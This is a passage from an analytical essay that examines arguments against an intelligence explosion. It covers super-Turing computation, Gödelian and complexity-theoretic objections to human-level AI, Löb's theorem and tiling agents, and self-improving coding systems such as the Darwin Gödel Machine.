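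There may be nothing like the crystal. Some people have hoped that quantum computers would belong to a higher computational class, but Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argued that current evidence doesn't support this. A finite region of space can store only a limited amount of information, and measuring a quantum state reveals only part of the information in it. An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum computer, although usually very slowly, so a quantum computer can solve some problems much faster but isn't in a higher class.

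Another proposal, which nobody has a practical way to try, uses black holes. In theory, an observer who fell into a suitable rotating black hole could receive signals from a computer that had run outside for an infinite time, while only a finite time passed for the observer. The computer would run the program in question and send a signal if the program stopped. If no signal had come by a certain moment, the observer would know that the program never stops.

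Grabowska and Gunia concluded that superintelligence, if it comes, will not come through quantum technology alone. Their conclusion applies only to quantum technology. They also observed that researchers who discuss superintelligence usually don't mention super-Turing computation, understandably, since few of them think a superintelligent machine would need it.

### If people are super-Turing

Step 4 would be much more plausible if people were super-Turing, because anything that surpassed us in every respect would then have to be super-Turing too. So although Chalmers treats Bringsjord's two arguments separately, the main one is much weaker without the secondary one's premise that people are super-Turing.

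Chalmers saw little reason to believe that claim, and Bringsjord gave no argument for it in the symposium. Elsewhere Bringsjord has appealed to Gödel's theorem, as Lucas and Penrose did. Chalmers rejects such arguments, and Rapaport noted in *Will AI Succeed?* that none has won general acceptance.

Even if people are super-Turing, AI need not remain Turing-level. Chalmers again argued, as he had for premise 1, that engineers could build a machine around whatever physical process gives the brain its powers. The theorem about what Turing-level machines can create wouldn't apply to super-Turing engineers. Bringsjord therefore needed a further premise, that the resources people use to create AI are Turing-level even though people are not. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord gave no argument for this either.

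Bringsjord also gave a more cautious version of the secondary argument. Suppose that people are like infinite-time Turing machines, idealised computers that can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on. (Such a machine can solve the halting problem by running a program through all its steps and then checking whether it ever stopped.) Suppose also that AI and the process of creating it are both Turing-level. AI then never reaches the human level. Bringsjord pointed out that these suppositions are consistent with one another, and he concluded only that the equivalence premise isn't *certain*. That is correct, but Chalmers never claimed certainty, and consistent suppositions can still be very improbable.

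The main argument is therefore in difficulty whether or not nature contains super-Turing processes. If it doesn't, and people are part of nature, then people are Turing-level and nothing supports the claim that AI++ must be more than that. If it does, a Turing-level machine with robot arms might be able to use those processes. Bringsjord can escape by holding that human minds are super-Turing because of something outside nature, which no engineer can use. He may be willing to say this, since in the interview he doubted whether a thought is a physical thing at all. But the argument would then depend mainly on a disputed claim about the mind rather than on the theorem.

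### Is only speed left?

In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord anticipated the reply that machines could improve without moving up a class. He said they could then only get faster, and that speed has little to do with intelligence. He argued that nobody cares whether Aristotle's great insight in logic took him a month, that painting very fast doesn't make Picasso better than Rembrandt, and that nobody thinks less of Proust for sometimes taking a long time over a single sentence.

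He is right that faster hardware does not necessarily bring greater intelligence, as Hutter's tic-tac-toe world showed. But a machine can also improve by using better methods, without faster hardware or a higher computational class. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from one to a billion one at a time, which takes about a billion steps. Another program on the same computer could get the same sum by multiplying a billion by a billion and one and then halving the result, which takes only a few steps.

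Bringsjord made nearly the same point a few minutes earlier. He accused people who base predictions about AI on the growth of computing power of having a "hardware fetish", and said it is harder to work out which processes to run on the hardware. If so, a machine could make the kind of progress he considers important by finding better processes, without becoming super-Turing.

He could answer that a better method only gets sooner to an answer that a worse method would have reached eventually. This is true for a Turing-level machine with unlimited time and memory. But "speed" then covers every improvement a computer could make, and it no longer sounds trivial. A program that prints every possible text, starting with the shortest, will eventually print the whole of Proust's novel, though this will take far longer than the age of the universe. If that program differs from Proust only in speed,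 then speed includes most of what we mean by talent.

All his examples also concern people who finished their work within a human lifetime. It matters little to us whether Aristotle needed a day or a month, but if he had needed ten thousand years, he would never have written the *Organon*. When time is limited, a large enough difference in speed determines what gets done.

Faster hardware alone would matter to forecasters. An Aristotle who did a month's work in half a day would be no wiser, but he could do sixty months' work in a month. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running much faster "weak superhumanity", because he expected true superhuman intelligence to involve a good deal more. Grabowska and Gunia list two other forms of superintelligence that Nick Bostrom distinguished from speed superintelligence. Collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects into a far more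 capable system, and quality superintelligence thinks better as well as faster. Bringsjord's argument would exclude these only if they required a higher computational class, and neither obviously does. Large groups of people already do things that no individual could, though no one thinks such groups can solve the halting problem.

### Wiedermann's hierarchy

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann also based an argument on levels of computing power, but he placed people at a different level. His paper *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems* (2010) described an infinite hierarchy of AI systems, each able to solve strictly more problems than its predecessors. In 2012 he used such a hierarchy to argue against superintelligence, although the hierarchy seems at first to support the idea of an intelligence explosion.

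He began by objecting to the ordinary Turing machine as a model of the mind, because such a machine receives all its input at the start, works alone and starts every task with a blank tape. People and animals interact with their surroundings, change over the generations and carry on without a fixed end. So he modelled them as Turing machines that exchange an endless stream of symbols with the world and also receive "advice", a finite string of extra information from outside. The advice can depend on how many symbols the machine has read but not on which ones, and it need not be something a program could produce.

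The right advice makes such a machine super-Turing, because it lets the machine solve the halting problem. The machine needs only one short hint for each program length, the text of the longest-running program of that length that eventually stops. It runs that program to its end and counts the steps, then runs the program it has to judge for the same number of steps. If the second program is still running, it will never stop. The hints exist, as the complete tables do, but no algorithm can find them all.

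These machines can solve more problems when they get more advice, which produces the hierarchy. Wiedermann proposed an upper bound for people, rather than an exact level. The bound is a class called Σ₂ (sigma-two), which lies above anything a Turing machine can decide. Σ₂ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some condition holds?", where a computer can check the condition for any particular x and y. One example is whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs, which is true if there is a number x such that the program never stops on any input larger than x. Wiedermann offered the bound as a thesis, without a proof, and he didn't claim that people can solve everything in the class.

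Wiedermann supported it partly with a machine that never marks an answer as final. Suppose a computer has a lamp that stays red while it runs a program and turns green if the program stops. The lamp always ends up showing the right colour, so in a sense the computer solves the halting problem. But if it ran the prime-number search from the earlier example, the lamp would be red today, and nobody watching could tell whether it would stay red. Wiedermann compared this to the way people change their minds over a hard problem. The comparison may be good, but it doesn't give people an advantage over machines, because an ordinary laptop with a lamp can do the same thing.

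The rest of his model also fails to show that people can compute things that computers cannot. He warned that biologists who model a bacterium as a Turing machine should not conclude that the bacterium is as powerful as the model. The same caution applies to modelling people as machines with advice, unless somebody shows that people actually receive the right advice. Unpredictable outside influences are not enough. An endless series of coin tosses is almost certain to be a sequence that no program prints, but mathematicians have proved that random tosses don't help a computer solve the halting problem.

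He argues, roughly, that a superintelligent machine would have to solve problems that people can't solve even in principle. This would take non-computable information, and he argues that nobody knows a practical way to obtain it systematically and that faster computers wouldn't make up for the lack of it. Among the five-state Turing machines that stop, the longest-running one takes 47,176,870 steps. The record for ten states exceeds a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on) that contains more than seven trillion 3s. A computer whose speed doubled every year for a thousand years would become about 10³⁰¹ times faster, which is negligible by comparison.

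The argument about computing power is convincing, and it is consistent with Walsh's remark about undecidable problems. The conclusion about superintelligence depends on requiring a superintelligent machine to solve problems that people can't solve even in principle. Wiedermann thought it conceivable that AI would sooner or later reach the human level, and he expected future systems to solve problems people can solve in principle "substantially faster and more reliably". A machine that did the next thousand years of human mathematics in a week would fit that description, but he would still not call it superintelligent. Chalmers's definition of AI++ doesn't require a machine to solve problems that people can't solve in principle. Neither does Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which has only to far surpass what people actually do.

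## Arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

If people can't build a machine as intelligent as themselves, Chalmers's first premise is false and an intelligence explosion can't start. Lucas and Penrose tried to show with Gödel's theorem that people can't build such a machine. Landgrebe and Smith tried to show it with the mathematics of complex systems, and Iris van Rooij and other cognitive scientists with complexity theory. A recent theorem about AI systems that never give a false answer also seems at first to show it, but its authors claim less.

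### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose gave his version in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989. In outline, it runs:

1. A machine that does arithmetic follows fixed rules, so some formal system, F, proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that the machine can establish.
2. If F is consistent, there is a true sentence, G, that F cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
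4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot.

Nothing here depends on which machine it is, so if the argument works, no machine can match the human mind.

Step 2 is Gödel's theorem, which applies to any F strong enough for elementary arithmetic. The weak step is step 3. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. The mathematician can follow that proof, but F can prove the same conditional. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent, and a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

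A mathematician may well know that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But a believer in human-level AI will propose a machine that matches her mathematical ability, and its formal system might run to billions of lines. She would have to check it using the very reasoning whose consistency is in doubt. Summarizing the debate in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give as a core objection that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, when Frege's second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that these laws led to a contradiction.

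We can also infer little about a person's intelligence from the fact that there is a truth he can't assert. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Even if step 3 were right, premise 1 could still be true. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026) that Penrose allows that human thought may be a computational process in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine can carry out. Chalmers says engineers could then use the same process, unless it isn't physical or they can never reproduce it. Gödel's theorem supports neither of those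 claims.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody can engineer artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human being. In the reconstruction by Rapaport, who worked at the same university as Smith, the main steps are these:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
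2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human neurocognitive system is complex, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They call a system complex if it is never in equilibrium, evolves, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. This is different from being complicated, since a complicated machine may still obey equations that engineers can write down. Turbulence is one of the simplest cases, and people and their conversations are much harder ones.

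Rapaport's main objection was that step 3 holds, at most, for the mathematics we have now. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean that no mathematics could ever be enough. They compare their claim with the proof about the halting problem, but they support it with a long survey of existing methods and reasons why each falls short, rather than a proof. They concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that leading scientists (they cite Feynman and Heisenberg) have ruled out the revolution that AGI would need. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

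He also doubts step 2. Landgrebe and Smith say we can't build models that predict what will happen in a conversation, but people hold conversations without predicting them. They want self-driving cars to have mathematically provable reliability, which human drivers don't have. Against step 1, he argues that an AI doesn't need to work the way a brain does. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to perform somewhere within it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

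I think the objection to step 2 is the most damaging, because predicting a system is a different task from doing what it does. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". A weather model does this, and after a few weeks its storms are no longer in the same places as the real ones. It is then useless as a forecast, but it still produces realistic weather. Likewise, an artificial mathematician could still be a good mathematician even if its thoughts diverged from those of the person it was modelled on.

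### Their reply of October 2026

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer two common objections, one from theory and one from benchmark scores. They now state the formal core of the argument in terms of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once.

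They illustrate the failure of ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9, so a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round. If she starts with £100, she has about 50p after 100 rounds. The average over all possible players is then more than £13,000, because a few become immensely rich.

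Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations an AI system meets in use will never come from the same distribution as its training data. Standard machine learning theory assumes that they do. Without that assumption, Landgrebe and Smith say, good results in training and testing give "no guarantee as to future performance".

There is indeed no guarantee, but that doesn't mean the system will fail. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee of coping in Lisbon, yet most people manage. Non-ergodicity doesn't by itself make a process impossible to model, since a beginner can write a program that simulates Peters's non-ergodic gamble. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, some other feature of those systems must make them impossible to model, and they give no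 theorem about it.

Their account of people makes the difficulty worse. They say the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. They are also strict materialists, so by their own account the brain is a physical system that does, with limited experience, what they think no machine will ever do.

Landgrebe and Smith's objections to arguments *for* AGI are stronger. The universal approximation theorem establishes that a large enough neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain as closely as anyone likes. Some people infer that a network can therefore be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, that real environments don't stay within a fixed domain, and that intelligence may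 not be a stable function. The first point alone is enough to show that the inference is invalid.

They also discuss the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which says that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain this way would require measuring the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can do. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to simulate a brain particle by particle. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't be a predictive model of an open environment. But a person isn't such a model either, and a simulation that could see, hear and speak would cope with the environment as well as the person did, which would be enough for premise 1.

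They argue that high benchmark scores prove little, because test questions leak into training data, some tests are faulty, and developers optimise for whatever the tests measure. They don't claim that this proves their thesis, since a bad test of a capability doesn't show that the capability is absent. They predict that machines will fail on tests that use constantly renewed material they weren't trained on. But they acknowledge that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to resist leaks. This progress fits poorly with the prediction, though it doesn't refute a claim about what machines will never do.

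### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, the standard used to define the class P, and intractable if no method does. For a problem of size n = 100, a polynomial-time method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while an exponential-time method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

According to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, with error-free data and free use of every learning method, present or future. The data consist of pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

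Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in s. Guessing at random scores |Bₛ|/|B|, which is 1% if there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show ten of them. The program has to beat random guessing by a margin, ε(n), which may be tiny but may not shrink faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

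Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to this problem would give a fast solution to another problem already known to be intractable. The other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, concerns a set of n-bit strings, where each string is labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable.

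Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method, M. We could give M the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the program it produces on fresh strings. If the program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist, because that is the only alternative the problem allows. If M fails on repeated attempts, there is almost certainly no perfect predictor. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so there is no such M.

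Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything engineers build in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind. They call such systems decoys and add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The proof starts with data from human behaviour, but its reduction uses data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn from human behaviour and be useless on other sources. For example, a program that learns to predict people's chess moves can use the rules of chess, and it doesn't also have to learn labels from a cryptographic function designed to look random. The reduction shows only that no fast method learns from *every* source that can be sampled quickly. Guerzhoy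 notes that learning theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

He tests the proof by replacing human behaviours with the labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

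Repairing the proof would be hard, because it would take a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that no learning method happens to suit that behaviour, as some kinds of network suit images. Guerzhoy considers one shortcut, which is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour may include the outputs of functions that nobody can learn. But people usually do long calculations on paper, and a learner that sees their working has a much easier task. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning may be impossible, but we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable.

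His diagnosis looks correct to me, and there is a further gap between the theorem and premise 1. The theorem is about behaving like a person, which matters to cognitive scientists because they want to explain people. An intelligence explosion requires ability, which a machine can have without behaving like a person. The best chess programs, for example, beat every human player, and their games are easy to tell apart from human ones.

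### How many of these arguments are about learning?

Guerzhoy's later paper, from a workshop at ICML 2026 (one of the main machine-learning conferences), sorts arguments against language models into five types. A sceptic may claim that human-level use of language is

- uncomputable,
- computable but intractable,
- impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data,
- beyond what a language model can represent, or
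- not a computational process at all.

Lucas and Penrose's argument usually belongs to the first type. The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", which stitch together phrases they have seen, belongs to the fourth. A model that only looks back over a fixed number of words can't add two numbers of arbitrary length. But Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many arguments are really claims about learning, even when they sound stronger. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could in principle represent one, so his argument depends on whether it can learn one from text.

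This finding partly reflects Guerzhoy's sorting rules. By default, he counts a sceptic's claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning. But Landgrebe and Smith's recent paper fits the pattern even without that default, since they concede that what a network can represent is not the bottleneck and question whether it can learn the right function.

Most claims of this type depend on the method and on how much data researchers can feasibly use, so they can be true of one generation of systems and false of the next. They support the conclusion that a given method won't produce human-level AI, and only while researchers use that method.

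Guerzhoy also argues against the view that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. Physical processes produced people, so, he argues, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He suggests that it may be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. This inference is hasty, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, not how much any single case needs. The same point counts against van Rooij and colleagues. Human beings deal with situations of limited size, and the theorem doesn't establish how many steps it would take to learn what they do at that size.

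### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The title of Panigrahy and Sharan's paper suggests a limit on what AI can do. Its result, which also appears in the proceedings of the 2026 conference FORC, depends on three strict definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may always reply "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
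- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a case, the system has some chance of solving that case too.

Panigrahy and Sharan proved that no system can be accurate, trusted to be accurate, and always at least as capable as people. The simplest version of the proof uses a system, A, that judges whether programs always stop. A always gives some reply, and always the same one to the same question. A program can be written that asks A whether the program itself always stops. If A answers yes, the program loops for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate A can't answer yes, because the answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer.

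They extended the result in several directions. One version concerns whether a program stops within T steps. For any T, there is a program for which A needs almost T steps to answer, while a person who trusts A has a short proof. Even when T is a trillion, the proof takes only a paragraph. Another version lets A give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. There is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but about which A always answers "don't know".

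None of this limits AI capability in general. By this standard, a system that misses a single case lacks human-level reasoning, even if it has solved every famous open problem in mathematics. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They also consider building a new system, A′, that handles the program that defeated A. Another program will defeat A′, but no program in this series defeats every system. A second AI that trusted A could settle A's case with the same short proof that a person uses.

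A person can be in A's position too. Suppose Alice never makes a mistake, says "don't know" when she isn't sure, and is trusted by Bob. Somebody writes a program that asks Alice whether it will stop, and loops forever if she says yes. Alice can't say yes, because she would be wrong, so Bob knows that the program stops once she has replied. By the paper's definition, Alice falls short of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from Lucas and Penrose's claim about minds and machines in general.

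The theorem also allows for a system that reasons at the human level but sometimes makes mistakes, as people do. Good's ultraintelligent machine could make occasional mistakes and still design a better machine.

### What it would take to show that human-level AI is not near

None of these arguments proves that human-level AI is impossible, so anyone who uses them against a forecast for the 2030s has to add a premise about time.

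Followers of Lucas and Penrose would have to name a task in AI research that depends on a process no Turing machine can carry out. Recognising the Gödel sentence of an enormous formal system wouldn't qualify, because AI research doesn't require it. They would then need evidence that building a device to use that process would take decades.

Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that progress has to wait for new mathematics and that the wait will be long. If they can't show this, flat scores on freshly written tasks as developers trained larger and larger systems would still be evidence against an early date, whether or not they are right about complex systems. They would also have to explain why AI research is beyond AI's reach. Much of it is software engineering, and they grant in a footnote that language models are very effective at that when people review the output carefully.

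Van Rooij and colleagues mention the next few decades, but nothing in their theorem is measured in years. To support a claim about decades, they would need to establish the minimum computation required to learn from human behaviour itself, for problems of the size people actually face, and compare it with a forecast of computing power. They would also need to show that a machine must behave like a person to do AI research.

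Panigrahy and Sharan make no claim about dates. To derive one from their theorem, someone would have to show that AI researchers keep encountering programs that query an AI system about themselves, and that developers couldn't pass those cases to a second system.

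## Can a system prove that its successor is better?

Even if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, premise 3 requires that machine to design a better one. A machine that rewrites its own code could easily make itself worse, so it seems to need a way to check each new version before adopting it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that nobody has shown recursive self-improvement (a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same) to be possible. Several of its reasons concern the limits of such checks, and the most important of these rest on theorems by Henry Gordon Rice and Martin Löb. The theorems suggest the objection that continued self-improvement requires a guarantee that each change is an improvement, and that no system can give itself this guarantee.

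### The Gödel machine

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that changes itself only when it has a guarantee. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world, by any method the designers like, and the other searches for proofs.
2. The designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program and whatever they know about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life.
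3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program. For each one, it looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
4. When it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The proof only has to establish which choice would bring more utility, not how much either would bring. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

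Schmidhuber also proved that each rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that starting it at once is better than waiting for an alternative. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search, so a proof that switching is better already accounts for any rewrites the search might find later. But if the axioms misdescribe the world, a provable improvement may be a mistake.

But the machine must ignore every useful rewrite that it can't prove useful. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements about rewrites may be unprovable from its axioms, however long it searches. Others may have proofs that are too long to find in time. The machine can't get around this by changing its axioms. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that it can replace them only with theorems that already follow from the original ones.

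Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, because he thought that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely test changes and adopt them without proof. Suppose a programmer gives an AI system a new tool for testing code. The tool may help, or it may confuse the system if its training didn't prepare it for that tool. In practice nobody can prove which will happen, but a day of trials might be enough to find out.

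### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could identify all the good chess programs, under some definition that excludes programs that never produce a move. To find out whether another program, P, ever stops, we could write a program that first runs P and then, if P stops, plays exactly like a known good chess program. The combined program is good if and only if P stops. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

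Giving better answers than the present version is also a property of what a program computes, so no general test for it exists. Yampolskiy made a stronger claim, that it is impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for any non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. That goes too far if it means that some programs can't be tested by anyone. As with the halting problem, a particular program may still be easy to judge, such as a chess program that resigns on its first move.

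A designer also chooses which programs to consider. If it can't tell whether a candidate is an improvement, it can discard it and try another. Yampolskiy himself accepted that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem raised by Rice's theorem. Schmidhuber added that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a finite number of events in its lifetime.

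Yampolskiy's remaining worries about testing are more practical. A new version may be better at chess and worse at poker, and then somebody has to decide which matters more. He also thought a system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do in general, though it isn't hard in some fields. A weak chess player can't follow the reasoning of two programs far stronger than she is, but she can see that one beats the other in 90 games out of 100.

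### Löb's theorem and the tiling obstacle

Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove its own reliability. Let T be a system strong enough for elementary arithmetic, and let S be any sentence. Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

The quoted statement claims only that T's proofs of S are reliable, but a consistent system can prove this only if it can already prove S. Suppose S is the false sentence 0 = 1. If T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove everything.

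The proof relies on a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".

- Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, and putting this together with L gives a proof of S. So if T proves L, it proves S, and T can itself prove this conditional.
- By assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S". It therefore proves "if T proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
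- T can now prove that it proves L, and it follows that T proves S.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequences for self-improving machines in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if each machine in a series passes it on to the next. Suppose that machine A takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to build B, a more intelligent machine that follows the same rule and also uses T.

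A can't check each of B's actions in advance, because the point of building B is that B will think of things A can't. A knows only that T will prove the safety of whatever B does. To approve B, A therefore needs T to prove, for every action B might take, that if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A reliable T wouldn't prove that, so if T is reliable, A can't approve B.

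But A can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ consist of the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and T₃ adds it about T₂. A machine that uses T₃ can then approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ assumes that whatever T₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. After these three steps, the last machine can't approve a successor that uses T₀ or anything stronger.

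This countdown is less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion than it sounds. A machine with weaker axioms isn't necessarily less intelligent, since it may have better methods and faster hardware than its designer. The countdown also rules out only an endless series, and Chalmers's argument doesn't need one. In the earlier example with gains of 10%, 49 generations were enough, so the series could start at T₄₉. Starting at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would require little more than a larger number in the definition, although the designers would have to accept all the added assumptions.

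Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed avoiding the countdown with parametric polymorphism, which replaces the number of the level with an unknown, κ (kappa). A machine can then conclude only a slightly weaker version of what its successor proved, with κ − 1 in place of κ. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* says that such a machine never learns anything about the value of κ and can always approve another machine of the same kind.

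Another way around the obstacle is to accept high probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it follows updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would face.

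Demski and colleagues make demanding assumptions. In the most realistic version of their theorem, each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and can't force further modifications, limits they call "obviously severe". The agent must also be able to judge how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem concerns a machine that has no reason to change, whereas an intelligence explosion requires machines that change a great deal. It is more relevant to whether a machine's goals would last than to how quickly its abilities would grow.

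### The Darwin Gödel Machine

None of these obstacles would stop a system that improves itself without proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built one by replacing Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some software that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

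1. It selects an agent from an archive, favouring those that have high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds the feature to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents matters because one of them may have a feature that proves useful several generations later.

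Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, whose tasks involve changing existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents acquired better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs, among other features, without anyone proving that any of these changes would help.

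The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications, and that version did worse than the full system. This suggests that the later agents were better at modifying agents as well as at solving the test problems, which is the kind of feedback that an intelligence explosion requires.

These results also count against an impossibility proof that Yampolskiy sketched. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself so that it can. The rewriting could count as part of the program's solution, so the program was able to solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But this argument uses "able" both for what a program can do as it is and for what it can do after rewriting itself. The first agent in the SWE-bench experiment solved 20% of the tasks, and 80 rounds of rewriting led to an agent that solved 50%. We could say that the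 first agent was "able" to reach 50% all along, but the rewriting still produced a better agent.

The system was still far from redesigning itself completely. It changed only the software around its language model, and its agents couldn't alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues left the training of a new model to future work, mainly because of the computation it would take.

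### Its successors

Later systems have scored higher, but the best known figures come from different models and sets of tasks, so they don't form a single trend. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and 78.3% on a set of the same size for the Mendel Gödel Machine, which used a different model.

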